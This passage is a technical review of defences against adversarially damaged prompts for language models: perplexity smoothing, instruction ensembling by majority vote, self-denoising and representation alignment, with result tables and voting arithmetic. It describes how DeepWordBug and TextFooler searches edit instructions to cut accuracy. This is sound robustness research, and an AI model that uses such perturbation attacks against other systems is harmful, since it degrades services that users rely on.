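| 0.7 | 4.9 | 51.1% |

Accuracy rises slightly as perplexity falls, levels off, and then drops by 20 points between weights of 0.6 and 0.7. This is the most direct demonstration that minimising perplexity can destroy an instruction. However, the method tested here can write any text. Perplexity smoothing keeps the stop words, labels and sentence structure, so it is very unlikely to turn a sentiment task into long division. Its errors are more likely to resemble the switch from "sentiment" to "quality" in the constructed example.

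Low perplexity can also go with poor accuracy when every prompt is sensible. On CoLA, Liu and colleagues compared four kinds of prompt for Mistral 7B:

| Prompts for CoLA | Perplexity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 15.72 | 61.76% |
| Lowest-perplexity prompts from the pool of Gonen and colleagues | 8.24 | 43.42% |
| Plain paraphrase, with no weight on perplexity | 78.01 | 39.48% |
| Monotonic paraphrasing | 14.89 | 63.96% |

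Selecting prompts for low perplexity nearly halved their perplexity but lowered accuracy by 18 points, to below the 50% expected from guessing on a two-way task. The selected prompts came from a different pool than the originals, so their style may explain part of the drop. Plain paraphrasing was even less accurate, with a perplexity five times higher than the original's, so high perplexity is no safer. Monotonic paraphrasing had the highest accuracy, but its 2.2-point lead over the original is smaller than the spread among the five prompts in each group.

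With Starling 7B, another small open model, monotonic paraphrasing reached 69.62% on CoLA at a perplexity of 8.56. Perplexities from different models are not strictly comparable, but two nearly equal values accompanied accuracies 26 points apart, so it is hard to infer much from perplexity alone. Starling's reported average gain of 1.85 points came entirely from CoLA; across the other six tasks, its accuracy fell by about a quarter of a point.

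### Monotonic paraphrasing on damaged instructions

Liu and colleagues also tested their method on malformed instructions, using Alpaca 7B on four classification datasets with six instructions each. The malformed instructions came from DeepWordBug, TextFooler and a third procedure that imitates English prompts written by speakers of other languages, with slight errors and ambiguities.

| Instruction | As given | Plain paraphrase | Monotonic paraphrasing |
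|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 56.7% | 58.3% | 65.9% |
| Characters altered | 51.0% | 53.6% | 65.8% |
| Words replaced | 52.4% | 57.4% | 67.2% |
| Imitated translation | 49.4% | 54.2% | 64.4% |

On instructions with altered characters, monotonic paraphrasing reduced the PDR from 0.10 to 0.002, recovering nearly all of the lost accuracy. It added 14.8 points to the accuracy on these instructions, but it also added 9.3 points on undamaged ones. Most of the gain therefore comes from finding wording that suits Alpaca better, and roughly 5.5 points come from undoing the damage.

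Alpaca is an old and weak model. Random guessing would score about 46% on these datasets, which leaves a lot of room for better wording to help. A recent model that already handles the clean instruction well would gain less. The results also can't be compared directly with those for perplexity smoothing, because Agrawal and colleagues tested it on other models and a partly different set of tasks. But they do show that a method can both lower perplexity and repair damaged instructions, as long as something ties the rewrite to the original.

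The method needs the target model's probability for every possible next token, so Liu and colleagues could not apply it to closed models such as ChatGPT and Claude. Perplexity smoothing can be used with closed models because it rewrites the instruction using only GPT-2 and DistilRoBERTa.

### No term for meaning

Perplexity smoothing has no counterpart to the second term in that formula, because neither model uses a word again once the program has blanked it out, and the final choice depends only on perplexity.

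Spelling correction has had a standard answer to this since the early 1990s. As *LipSpell* (2026) recounts, Church and Gale ranked each candidate word w for an observed misspelling x by

P(w) · P(x | w)

The first factor is how common the candidate w is, and the second is the probability that someone who meant to write w would type x instead. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the probability of "quality" in the blank is 0.08 and that of "sentiment" is 0.02. Suppose also that one in a thousand people who mean "sentiment" type "sentimnet", compared with one in a billion who mean "quality". The products are 0.00002 for "sentiment" and 0.00000000008 for "quality", so multiplying the factors selects the correct word, "sentiment". Perplexity smoothing in effect uses only the first factor, adapted to the context, and picks "quality".

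*A Comprehensive Approach to Misspelling Correction with BERT and Levenshtein Distance* (2024) describes a corrector that also blanks out misspelt words for a masked model to fill. It still takes the original misspelling into account by using Levenshtein distance, the number of single-character edits that separate two spellings. A similar check would be easy to add to perplexity smoothing and would probably help with typos, though Agrawal and colleagues did not try one.

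The model may have been able to use the discarded word as it was. Experiments in *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations* (2025) suggest that language models recover the meaning of damaged words before they reconstruct the clean text. The paper offers this as a hypothesis and finds that the ability weakens with longer noisy inputs. If the hypothesis is right, a model can often infer roughly what the user meant by "sentimnet". Replacing it with "quality", a fluent but wrong word, would remove that clue and leave no sign of an error.

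Preferring low perplexity also penalizes precise words. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) compares a handful of generated texts and finds the lowest perplexities for one that repeats itself and one with very simple vocabulary. The highest is for a well-formed sentence that uses "carrot" in an unexpected place. Instructions often depend on an unexpected word. One CoLA instruction asks whether a sentence is "grammatically correct", and a masked model might well predict "politically" in place of "grammatically".

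Agrawal and colleagues do not print any smoothed instructions or count the words that changed, so it is unknown how often such errors occurred in practice. The procedure does not take meaning into account, and the collapse of monotonic paraphrasing at high weights shows that ignoring meaning can severely damage results. The inference that ignoring meaning caused perplexity smoothing's poor results is well supported but not proven.

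### A different model does the scoring

Gonen and colleagues' argument is about how familiar a prompt is to the model that will use it. Wording familiar to GPT-2 may not be familiar to Llama 3 or Flan-T5, which ran the tasks.

The evidence on how much this matters is mixed. Liu and colleagues found that, even within Mistral 7B, a paraphrase's perplexity as output had little relation to its perplexity as input. Different models, however, can largely agree on which prompts are predictable, even when they disagree on which work best. OPT 175B and Bloom shared, on average, 7.1 of the ten lowest-perplexity prompts for each classification task, but only 3.1 of the ten most accurate.

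On this evidence, replacing GPT-2 with Llama 3 as the scorer might change the rankings less than one would expect, and the score would still lack a term for meaning. The mismatch between the two models is real, but any harm from it is inferred, because Agrawal and colleagues used only GPT-2 as the scorer.

GPT-2 scores the instruction without the sample that will follow it. This seems harmless, since Liu and colleagues found correlations of 0.84 to 0.97 between an original prompt's perplexity alone and its average perplexity with samples attached. Sentence length may matter more. Lu, Zhu and colleagues noticed that perplexity is biased towards longer sentences, so they restricted their pilot test to sentences of 14 or 15 words. The ranking step of perplexity smoothing compares the instruction before and after a word is deleted, so the change in score reflects both the oddness of the word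 and the shorter text.

### Substituted words that already read well

Typos are easier to handle than TextFooler's word substitutions because they stand out. Some of the substitutions read naturally. When "Evaluate the sentiment" becomes "Estimating the emotion", for example, the perplexity score gives little sign of the change. With n set to 10, the program will still blank out "emotion", but nothing in the method specifically favours restoring "sentiment", and it can fill the gap with a word more common than either.

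Other substitutions are easy to detect but hard to undo. In another altered instruction that Agrawal and colleagues print, "the given pair of sentences" has become "the made coupling of condemns". Perplexity would flag this, but to replace "coupling" the masked model has to fill in "the made ____ of condemns", where both neighbouring content words are also wrong. For the last word, the best clue to "sentences" is "condemns" itself, since to sentence people is to condemn them, but the program removes it before looking for a replacement.

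This weakness is also inferred from the procedure. Testing it would require sorting damaged instructions by how much the damage raised their perplexity, then checking whether smoothing did worse when the rise was smallest. Agrawal and colleagues report results by attack program, which separates typos from substitutions but not fluent substitutions from clumsy ones.

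## How instruction ensembling votes over several wordings

Agrawal and colleagues also tested instruction ensembling, in which a language model writes several repaired versions of the damaged instruction. The model then answers each sample under every version, and the most common answer becomes the final one. Perplexity smoothing uses a single rewrite, so if "sentiment" becomes "quality", every sample gets the wrong task. With ensembling, one bad repair does no harm as long as most of the others are good, so the method's value depends on how often several repairs are wrong at once.

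### The procedure

With the settings that Agrawal and colleagues chose, ensembling runs as follows:

1. Give the model the damaged instruction inside a meta-prompt, a fixed request to restore a sentence that an attack may have altered. The meta-prompt lists words that the model must leave alone and includes three worked examples of damaged instructions with their repairs.
2. Sample five replies at temperature 1. These are the five wordings.
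3. Run every data sample under each wording, which gives five labels per sample.
4. Return the label that most of the five runs produced.

Temperature controls how random the model's choice of words is. At temperature 0 the model always takes the most probable next token, so five requests would return the same text. At temperature 1 it samples each token according to its probability, so the replies can differ. If the damage is one obvious typo, though, the model may well write the same sentence five times. Agrawal and colleagues describe no step that removes duplicates.

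A simpler defence, self-denoising, uses the same meta-prompt. The model repairs the instruction once, at temperature 0, and runs the task with the repaired version. Ensembling randomly samples several repaired versions, runs the task with each, and takes a vote over the answers.

Most of the extra model calls come from the vote. Writing the five wordings takes five short calls per instruction, but running all five on a test set of 5,500 samples takes 27,500 task queries instead of 5,500.

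Agrawal and colleagues chose five votes because an odd number cannot tie between two labels, and all three of their tasks have two. With three labels, such as "entailment", "neutral" and "contradiction", five votes can split 2–2–1, which requires a tie-breaking rule. A two-label task can also tie if one reply contains neither label, since that leaves four votes.

### The arithmetic of five votes

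The usual argument for voting is Condorcet's eighteenth-century jury theorem, which Maloyan (2026) applies to committees of models in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*. If an odd number of voters make errors independently and each is right more than half the time, the majority is right more often than any single voter, and its accuracy grows with the size of the committee. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) notes that the original theorem also assumes that there are exactly two options, every voter picks one, and all voters are equally accurate.

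For five voters who are each right with probability p, the majority is right when three, four or five of them are:

P(majority right) = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

At p = 0.7 the three terms are 0.309, 0.360 and 0.168, which add up to 83.7%. At p = 0.4 they add up to 31.7%, so voting is less accurate than using a single wording.

| Accuracy of one voter | Accuracy of five independent voters |
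|---|---|
| 40% | 31.7% |
| 50% | 50.0% |
| 60% | 68.3% |
| 70% | 83.7% |
| 80% | 94.2% |
| 90% | 99.1% |

The size of the majority matters as well. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives the probability that the majority is right when it leads by d votes:

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^d)

If five independent voters are each right 70% of the time, a 5–0 vote is right 98.6% of the time and a 4–1 vote 92.7%. A 3–2 vote is right 70% of the time, the same as a single voter, because two votes on each side cancel and leave one. At this accuracy, 44% of votes split 3–2. A user could have a person check those samples, but the margin is this informative only if the errors are independent.

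### Why repaired wordings share their errors

Each of the five wordings is drawn separately, so for a given damaged instruction and sample x, they give five independent votes. Each vote is correct with probability p(x), the chance that a freshly drawn wording leads to the right label, and the gain for that sample can be read off the table. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) proves that, with enough independent draws, the vote returns the most frequent answer. If that answer is wrong, adding more votes makes the error more likely.

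The trouble is that p(x) differs between samples, and a test set reports only its average. An average of 70% can come about in many ways, and they respond to voting very differently. The four cases below are invented:

| How the 70% arises | One wording | Vote of five |
|---|---|---|
| Every sample has a 70% chance | 70% | 83.7% |
| Half the samples have a 90% chance, half have 50% | 70% | 74.6% |
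| 70% of samples are always right, 30% always wrong | 70% | 70.0% |
| Half are always right, half have a 40% chance | 70% | 65.9% |

The jury theorem describes only the first row. In the last row, every wording produces the right answer 70% of the time, but voting still lowers accuracy by four points.

Repaired instructions are likely to fall below the first row for two reasons. First, all five repairs start from the same damaged text, so none of them can draw on what the damage destroyed. A fluent substitution, such as "emotion" for "sentiment", may survive all five. Second, the same model does the task under every wording. If it misclassifies a sarcastic film review under one instruction, it will probably do so under the other four.

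*Odds Law* (2026) puts a number on the loss for voters with a common cause of error. If γ is the correlation between any two votes, the vote share of n voters is as stable as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)γ)

independent ones. Five voters with a correlation of 0.5 are worth about 1.7, and no number of them is ever worth more than two.

On clean instructions, Agrawal and colleagues' models averaged 80.1% without a defence and 80.0% with ensembling. Independent voters with that accuracy would have reached about 94%. The repairs of a clean instruction are probably near copies of it, so this is where the voters share the most errors. The wordings can differ more when the instruction is damaged.

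Deliberate variety among the classifiers helps a majority vote, but they still share many errors. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) used one model as three classifiers of speakers at city council meetings, presenting the input differently to each. The majority vote was right 87.7% of the time, more often than any single classifier. Each classifier made 24% to 30% of its errors alone and shared the rest with at least one of the other two.

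Even separate models tend to fail on the same questions. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model. In *From Small to Large* (2026), a vote of twelve models on medical questions scored 88.0%, below the best single model's 88.3%, and cost 10.2 times as much. The best four-model committee, chosen in hindsight, reached only 89.4%. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026), which covers 28 models and four tasks, also reports that errors often fall on the same cases.

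These committees have a harder benchmark to beat than instruction ensembling does. They mix strong and weak models, and the fair benchmark is the strongest, since a user who knows which one that is can use it alone. Nobody knows which of five repaired wordings is best, so the fair benchmark for instruction ensembling is a typical wording. On the other hand, different models should disagree more than one model does when given five versions of the same sentence.

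Voting helps less when the wordings lead to the same errors, but it can still help. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) recounts that Ladha worked out in 1992 when a majority of correlated voters beats the average voter, and showed that groups whose errors run in opposite directions can do even better. That suggests making the wordings as different as possible, which sampling five repairs of one damaged sentence does not ensure. *Uncertainty-Aware Calibrated Clinical Text Classification with Large Language Models* (2025) uses eight handwritten templates that differ in the role given to the model, the phrasing of the request and the rules for the output.

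### Template ensembles

Researchers combined answers from several prompts before anyone applied the idea to damaged instructions. In *Mind Your Format*, Voronov, Wolf and Ryabinin (2024) studied templates, the layouts that turn a few worked examples and a test item into a prompt. One template might put "input:" before a review and "sentiment:" before its label, while another might use "text:" and a line break. Across 21 models, they found that templates that suited one model often failed on another, even within the same family. Since a user cannot look up a good template, they proposed combining the answers from several.

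Their method averages probabilities instead of counting votes. For each possible label c, it takes the probability that the model assigns to c under each of N templates and returns the label with the highest mean:

answer = the label c that maximises (1/N) Σ P(c | x, template i)

The table shows results for labelling film reviews as positive or negative, with two worked examples in the prompt and five templates per ensemble. Standard deviations are in brackets. The last column applies the five-vote formula to the single-template accuracy. This is only a rough comparison, because averaging is not the same as voting.

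| Model | One template | Ensemble of five | Five independent votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 1B | 65% (17) | 74% (7) | 76% |
| Falcon 7B | 77% (16) | 81% (0) | 92% |
| Falcon 40B | 79% (17) | 93% (1) | 93% |
| Llama 2 13B | 79% (17) | 85% (9) | 93% |
| Llama 2 70B | 83% (14) | 95% (1) | 96% |

Accuracy rose for every model, and for most of them the choice of templates almost stopped mattering. Falcon 40B and Llama 2 70B gained nearly as much as they would have if the templates' votes were independent, while Falcon 7B gained only 4 of a possible 15 points. The large gains probably arise because bad templates push a model towards one label regardless of the review, and averaging cancels these biases when some favour "positive" and others "negative". Errors from repairs of one damaged instruction are less likely to cancel, because the repairs inherit the same damage.

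Most models reached their best accuracy with ensembles of four or five templates, and larger ensembles added little. Smaller ensembles were less stable and sometimes lost accuracy when they included a poor template. This supports five as a reasonable size for instruction ensembling too, though Agrawal and colleagues chose it to avoid ties.

Voronov and colleagues also tried plain voting but dropped it because it did poorly on tasks with many classes. Five votes spread over a dozen labels often produce no clear winner, whereas probabilities also show when a label was a close second.

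### The 2025 comparison of methods

*When Punctuation Matters* (Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues, August 2025) tested template ensembles more broadly, comparing them with other ways of making models less sensitive to formatting on 52 tasks and eight open models of up to 9 billion parameters. The researchers varied capitalisation, spacing, separators and the style of the answer options, but kept the wording the same. For each task they measured the spread, which is the gap in accuracy between the best and worst of ten formats. The baseline was an ordinary prompt with two worked examples.

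| Method | Accuracy against the baseline | Models with a significantly smaller spread |
|---|---|---|
| Batch calibration | Higher on all eight models | 6 of 8 |
| Template ensembles | Lower | 4 of 8 |
| Fine-tuning on varied formats | Much higher | 1 of 8 |

Batch calibration estimates the model's bias towards each label across a batch of samples and subtracts it. On these tasks it was more accurate and more stable than ensembling, without the extra queries that ensembling needs. Fine-tuning was accurate because it had the advantage of labelled training data.

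The lower accuracy of template ensembles contradicts Voronov and colleagues' results. Seleznyov and colleagues examined the individual members and found that a single format sometimes performed badly enough to lower the average. Suppose five formats give the correct one of two labels probabilities of 0.55, 0.60, 0.60, 0.55 and 0.02. The mean is 0.46, so averaging picks the wrong label, although a majority vote would pick the right one by 4–1.

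They tried majority voting on GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3, since providers of closed models often withhold the probabilities that averaging needs. On ten of the tasks, the average spread fell from 3.2 to 1.8 points for GPT-4.1 and from 4.5 to 2.8 for DeepSeek V3, shrinking in 19 of the 20 pairings of model and task. Accuracy rose by only a tenth of a point for each model, so for models that already handle formatting well, voting makes answers more consistent with effectively no change in accuracy. The tasks had two to four answer options, so the problem that Voronov and colleagues met with many classes did not arise.

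In one test of how the methods handle changed data, Seleznyov and colleagues removed samples from each dataset until 90% of those left belonged to one class. Every method scored lower. Batch calibration was hit hardest because it subtracts the model's leaning towards a label, which is a mistake when that label really is the most common. Its average rank among the five approaches worsened from 2.6 to 3.2. Template ensembles improved from 3.5 to 3.3 but still ranked behind the plain prompt, at 2.7. An ensemble averages over formats rather than samples, so it makes no assumption about how common each label is.

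Two further shifts applied only to the fine-tuned models. New combinations of familiar formatting made little difference to them, but training on data from a different source left them less accurate than the plain prompt. Ensembling requires no training, so it avoids this risk.

Neither study of templates damaged any words. *SecPE* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested deliberately altered text, but the alterations were in the samples rather than the templates, and the model, ALBERT, is an old one. Averaged over six tasks, an ensemble of four templates scored 57.2 on altered samples, compared with 51.3 for a single prompt, and 79.4 on clean samples, compared with 81.4. The two systems were also trained differently, so the vote may not explain either the gain in robustness or the loss of clean accuracy.

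### Bias and variance in a robot controller

*Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (Li, Tan and colleagues, October 2026) describes a robot experiment that shows what voting can and cannot fix. The researchers used OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model that its developers fine-tuned to take a camera image and a written instruction and output the robot's next movement instead of words. In simulated tasks, the researchers rephrased the instruction, queried the model once per phrasing and combined the resulting movements.

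They write the movement that the model proposes under wording k as

A_k = a* + b_k + ε_k

where a* is a correct movement, b_k is the systematic error that wording k causes, and ε_k is random error that averages zero. If the robot executes the mean of K proposals, its expected squared error is

‖ (1/K) Σ b_k ‖² + (1/K²) Σ E‖ε_k‖²

The first term is the bias, which shrinks only if the errors caused by different wordings cancel out. The second is the variance, which shrinks as K grows.

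Self-consistency, a common technique, samples several answers to one prompt and keeps the most frequent. Every answer has the same bias b, so the technique reduces the variance but not the bias. A vote over several wordings replaces the bias of one prompt with the average bias of all of them, which can make the result worse if the original prompt was the best of the set.

In practice the researchers did not execute the mean, since the average of two grasps from opposite sides of an object is a collision. They executed the medoid, the proposal with the smallest total distance to the others, which works as a majority vote for movements. Each result below comes from 250 attempts:

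| Proposals combined | Success |
|---|---|
| Training instruction alone | 85.6% |
| One paraphrase alone | 47.6% |
| Training instruction and three paraphrases | 68.8% |
| Three paraphrases | 53.2% |
| Four random runs of the training instruction | 86.4% |
| Four random runs of one paraphrase | 58.0% |

Rewording the instruction cut the success rate by 38 points. Voting over four wordings recovered about half of that loss, but only because one of the four was the training instruction, and using that instruction alone would have recovered all of it. Voting over paraphrases alone scored 5.6 points higher than a single paraphrase, which could be chance. Voting over repeated runs of one paraphrase did at least as well as voting over three different ones. Voting therefore removed some random error but not the bias the paraphrases shared. Executing the model's most confident movement scored 57.6%,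 so confidence was also a poor way to choose among wordings.

Instruction ensembling corresponds to the row with three paraphrases, because the undamaged instruction is never available to the defence. The decomposition extends to it easily. Let b be the average bias of all the repairs that the model might write for one damaged instruction, and let d_k be the amount by which repair k departs from that average. For K independent repairs, the expected squared error of the mean becomes

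‖b‖² + (1/K) ( E‖d‖² + E‖ε‖² )

Voting reduces random error and d, the effects specific to individual repairs, but it does not reduce b, the damage that repairs have in common. The formula does not apply exactly to classification, because labels are not distances, but b corresponds to the samples on which most repairs lead to the wrong answer.

### Why the robot results are an extreme case

OpenVLA's developers fine-tuned it for this benchmark on ten instructions, one per task, and the benchmark tests it on exactly the same wording. Any paraphrase is therefore absent from the fine-tuning data and likely to work worse than the original. Llama 3 and Flan-T5, the models in Agrawal and colleagues' study, were trained on many phrasings of many tasks, so a sensible rewording should bias them much less. This fits the study's results on damaged instructions, where ensembling cut the average PDR by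 a third.

Combining wordings made little difference for a stronger robot policy, OpenVLA-OFT, which has the same underlying model but also uses a wrist camera and readings of the arm's position. On the standard version of the same tasks, every way of combining wordings came within 1.6 points of the training instruction alone. With an extra mug added as a distraction, voting scored 90.0% against 88.6%, a difference within the margin of error. Combining wordings could do little harm here because the policy often found the right object without needing the instruction.

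On another set of tasks, where the instruction is the only indication of what the robot should do, using a single paraphrase lowered OpenVLA-OFT's score by 10.4 points. Voting with the training instruction included still scored 4 points lower than using that instruction alone.

Training on varied wordings fixed the problem in the model itself. Li and colleagues fine-tuned OpenVLA for about an hour on its original demonstrations, with 210 paraphrases in place of the ten fixed sentences. Success with a paraphrase rose from 47.6% to 83.6%, while success with the original instruction fell from 85.6% to 81.6%, which was within the margin of error. A second copy, given the same extra training on only the original sentences, still lost 32 points when the instruction changed. The improvement extended to phrasings the model had never seen. Training on paraphrases also reduced the loss from typos and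 odd capitals from 28.8 points to 6.8, although it had included neither.

After this training, voting did no harm but brought no measurable benefit. Users who can train the model are better off doing that than voting, since OpenVLA-OFT needed almost three times as much computing at every step for four wordings as for one. Instruction ensembling is for users who can't train the model, including most customers of closed models.

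One author checked 240 of the paraphrases and judged that 78 had changed the task, even though another language model had approved them. Excluding those 78 did not materially change the results. Repairing an instruction could also change its task, and voting protects against this only when fewer than half of the repairs do so.

### Answers that are not labels

Voting works only when a program can tell which answers agree. For arithmetic problems, it can compare the final numbers, even if the working differs. Voting doesn't suit summaries, translations or advice, because five good replies may have hardly a sentence in common.

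One way round this is for a program to return the medoid, the reply most similar overall to the other four. If the only possible distances are 0 for identical replies and 1 for different ones, the medoid is the most common reply, so majority voting is a special case. Statisticians call the general method minimum Bayes risk selection, and Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which it improved generated text when the candidates came from several prompts. The quality of the selection depends on the similarity measure. A measure that counts shared words could rate a reply and its negation as nearly identical.

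Another option is to vote on a property of the reply rather than its text, as SmoothLLM does by classifying each response to a suspected jailbreak as harmful or harmless.

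## Perplexity smoothing and instruction ensembling tested side by side

Agrawal and colleagues tested perplexity smoothing and instruction ensembling on the same damaged instructions, along with two other kinds of defence. The models were less accurate with perplexity smoothing than with no defence. Ensembling recovered about a third of the lost accuracy, but asking the model once to repair the instruction recovered more and needed far less computing.

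### The experiment

The two models were Llama 3 8B Instruct and Flan-T5 Large, a much smaller model from Google. Each did three tasks, and each task had two possible labels. CoLA has about 1,000 sentences to mark as grammatical or not. QNLI has 5,500 question-passage pairs, and the model decides whether the passage contains the answer. SST-2 has 1,800 extracts from film reviews to label positive or negative.

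Each task had six instructions, three that stated the task directly and three that first gave the model a role, such as "Acting as a sentiment evaluator". Agrawal and colleagues attacked every instruction in two ways, with DeepWordBug's character edits and with TextFooler's word substitutions. At each step, the search program kept the most harmful edit and built on it. Such searches normally stop once the damage passes a threshold, but Agrawal and colleagues removed the threshold, so the program continued until it ran out of queries or permitted edits. With two models, this gives 72 combinations of model, instruction and attack for each defence.

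### Self-denoising and representation alignment

Agrawal and colleagues tested a single-repair version of self-denoising and an iterative version, which feeds each repair back to the model until the text stops changing or five rounds have passed.

The three worked examples in the repair request all show word substitutions and come from a task outside the test set. In two of them, "given pair of sentences" has become "made coupling of condemns". Several of the tested instructions also contain "given" and "sentence", so the examples may reveal some of the replacements TextFooler often makes. Self-denoising might do worse without such examples.

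A third version uses LoRA to fine-tune the model for the repair job. LoRA freezes the model's own weights and trains a small set of added ones. The training set, AdvMix, has 2,882 pairs of damaged and clean text, 88% of them data samples rather than instructions. Agrawal and colleagues excluded their test tasks from AdvMix but included text altered by TextFooler and DeepWordBug, so the model was trained on the same kinds of damage it was later tested on.

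Representation alignment leaves the text alone and changes how the model processes it. Inside the model, an instruction i becomes a list of numbers h(i), its hidden representation. Using AdvMix and LoRA again, Agrawal and colleagues trained the model to minimise

1 − cos( h(i), h(i′) )

where i′ is the damaged version of i, and cos is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. During training, the added weights are switched off for the clean text and on for the damaged text, so the clean representation stays fixed and the damaged one moves towards it. For Llama 3, they took the representation from layer 16 of 32, hoping to capture both spelling and meaning.

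The idea comes from Sun and colleagues, who wanted models to cope with unfamiliar wording. They trained a short prefix of artificial tokens so that a model would make similar predictions whether it was given an instruction or a paraphrase of it. On BIG-bench Lite, this raised accuracy with unfamiliar instructions from 42.9% to 46.6% for Alpaca 7B and from 51.9% to 53.7% for Flan-T5 3B. Accuracy with familiar instructions barely changed.

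### How much accuracy each defence saved

The table gives the PDR for each attack, averaged over models, tasks and instructions. The last column compares each defence's average PDR with that of the undefended models.

| Defence | PDR, word substitutions | PDR, character edits | Average PDR against no defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.174 | 0.077 | – |
| Perplexity smoothing | 0.182 | 0.110 | 16.3% worse |
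| Instruction ensembling | 0.130 | 0.037 | 33.3% better |
| Representation alignment | 0.113 | 0.053 | 33.8% better |
| Self-denoising, one repair | 0.130 | 0.016 | 41.7% better |
| Self-denoising, iterative | 0.125 | 0.015 | 44.3% better |
| Self-denoising, fine-tuned and iterative | 0.072 | 0.030 | 59.2% better |

Perplexity smoothing raised the PDR for both attacks, both models and all three tasks. The increase was 0.033 on character edits and 0.008 on word substitutions, although one would expect smoothing to handle character edits better because perplexity detects typos best. The likely reason is that the models could already read most of the typos, which reduced their accuracy less than half as much as substitutions did. They therefore had more accuracy to lose when smoothing replaced a typo with a fluent but wrong word.

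Zhu, Zhang and colleagues found something similar with a different repair program, which flagged suspicious words and replaced them with similarly spelt words from the vocabulary. It restored the original word 67% to 70% of the time but did not significantly raise accuracy in any of eight combinations of model and task. They concluded that confident wrong replacements do more harm than the corrupted words.

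Smoothing did the most harm on SST-2, where it raised the PDR from 0.134 to 0.172. That fits the earlier constructed example, in which "sentiment" turned into "quality", but three tasks are too few to establish a pattern.

Repeating the repair lowered the average PDR only from 0.073 to 0.070 and slightly raised it on QNLI. Fine-tuning helped a lot with word substitutions, but on character edits the fine-tuned version had twice the PDR of the untuned one. Someone mainly worried about typos would do better with the untuned version, although its overall average is worse.

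Without a defence, Llama 3 had a PDR of 0.192, compared with 0.059 for Flan-T5, perhaps because Flan-T5 had already been trained on many similar tasks. One defence reduced the PDR to 0.122 for Llama 3 and 0.025 for Flan-T5.

### Accuracy on clean and damaged instructions

The next table adds clean accuracy, which Agrawal and colleagues report separately. The other two columns are calculations from their figures. Accuracy on damaged instructions is roughly

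clean accuracy × (1 − average PDR)

For the undefended models, the average PDR is 0.1255, and 80.1 × 0.8745 gives 70.0%.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Approximate accuracy on damaged instructions | Share of damaged instructions above which it pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.1% | 70.0% | – |
| Perplexity smoothing | 79.3% | 67.7% | never |
| Instruction ensembling | 80.0% | 73.3% | 3% |
| Representation alignment | 79.8% | 73.2% | 9% |
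| Self-denoising, one repair | 80.0% | 74.2% | 2% |
| Self-denoising, iterative | 80.0% | 74.4% | 2% |
| Self-denoising, fine-tuned and iterative | 79.1% | 75.1% | 17% |

The middle column is approximate because it multiplies two averages, and PDR is an average of ratios. The result is exact only if clean accuracy and PDR are uncorrelated across the 72 combinations. If, hypothetically, Llama 3's clean accuracy were ten points higher than Flan-T5's, the undefended figure would be 69.7% instead of 70.0%, and ensembling's gain would change by less than 0.1 points. Differences between tasks could add to the error, so the ranking of the defences is more reliable than the decimal places.

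### When a defence pays for itself

A defence that costs a little accuracy on clean instructions is worth having only if enough instructions are damaged. Let q be the share of damaged instructions, c the accuracy lost on clean ones and g the accuracy gained on damaged ones. The defence raises overall accuracy when q·g is greater than (1 − q)·c, which means when

q > c / (c + g)

Ensembling loses 0.1 points on undamaged instructions and gains about 3.3 on damaged ones, so it breaks even when 3% of instructions are damaged. Fine-tuned self-denoising loses 1.0 and gains about 5.0, so it breaks even at 17%. Perplexity smoothing loses accuracy on both kinds of instruction, so it isn't worthwhile whatever share of instructions is damaged.

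The low thresholds depend on a 0.1-point difference in clean accuracy, which may be noise. Because of rounding alone, scores reported as 80.1 and 80.0 could differ by anything from zero to 0.2 points, so ensembling's threshold could be anywhere between zero and 6%. The safest reading is that ensembling and untuned self-denoising reduce clean accuracy very little on these tasks.

Agrawal and colleagues call all the clean differences negligible, but for the fine-tuned version that depends on how often instructions are damaged. It scores 0.9 points lower than iterative self-denoising on clean instructions and only about 0.7 points higher on damaged ones, so it does better overall only if more than 57% of instructions are damaged. Few services receive that many, so the fine-tuned version is probably the wrong choice for most users, even though it has the best PDR.

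Ordinary typos would raise every threshold because they would do less harm than the search program's edits, which were selected to reduce accuracy. If typos reduced accuracy by a quarter as much and each defence recovered the same proportion of the loss, the threshold would be about 11% for ensembling and 44% for fine-tuned self-denoising. A company with a single fixed instruction can proofread it instead, so these defences make more sense for a service whose many users write their own instructions.

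### Five sampled repairs against one

Ensembling, which votes over five sampled repairs, and self-denoising with a single repair had the same PDR on word substitutions, 0.130. On character edits, ensembling did worse, with a PDR of 0.037 against 0.016, a difference of about 1.7 points of accuracy. On this evidence, running the task five times on every sample did not improve robustness.

One explanation is that voting only approximates what the single repair does directly. If the correct repair is also the most probable one, the single repair will usually find it, while sampling sometimes draws something else. Voting removes most of these sampling errors when they are rare, but fewer when they are frequent. With an obvious typo, the single repair is nearly always right, so sampling can improve little and may introduce errors.

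Sampling should help when the most probable repair is wrong but alternatives are better, or when several imperfect wordings still lead to the right label. These cases arise more often with word substitutions, which may be why ensembling matched perplexity smoothing on them. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that ensembling and alignment suit instructions whose meaning has shifted far from the original, but not subtler damage.

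The experiment cannot separate the effect of sampling from the effect of voting. A run with one repair sampled at temperature 1 would show whether voting helps at all. The gap came almost entirely from Llama 3, which had a PDR of 0.142 with ensembling and 0.122 with one repair. For Flan-T5, the figures were 0.026 and 0.025.

### How far the results carry

Agrawal and colleagues give no error bars, and their 72 combinations are less varied than they may appear, because the six instructions for each task are near-paraphrases of one another and every test on SST-2 reuses the same 1,800 extracts. The gap between ensembling (33.3%) and alignment (33.8%) is therefore small enough to count as a tie. There is stronger evidence that perplexity smoothing fails, because it does so in every breakdown they report.

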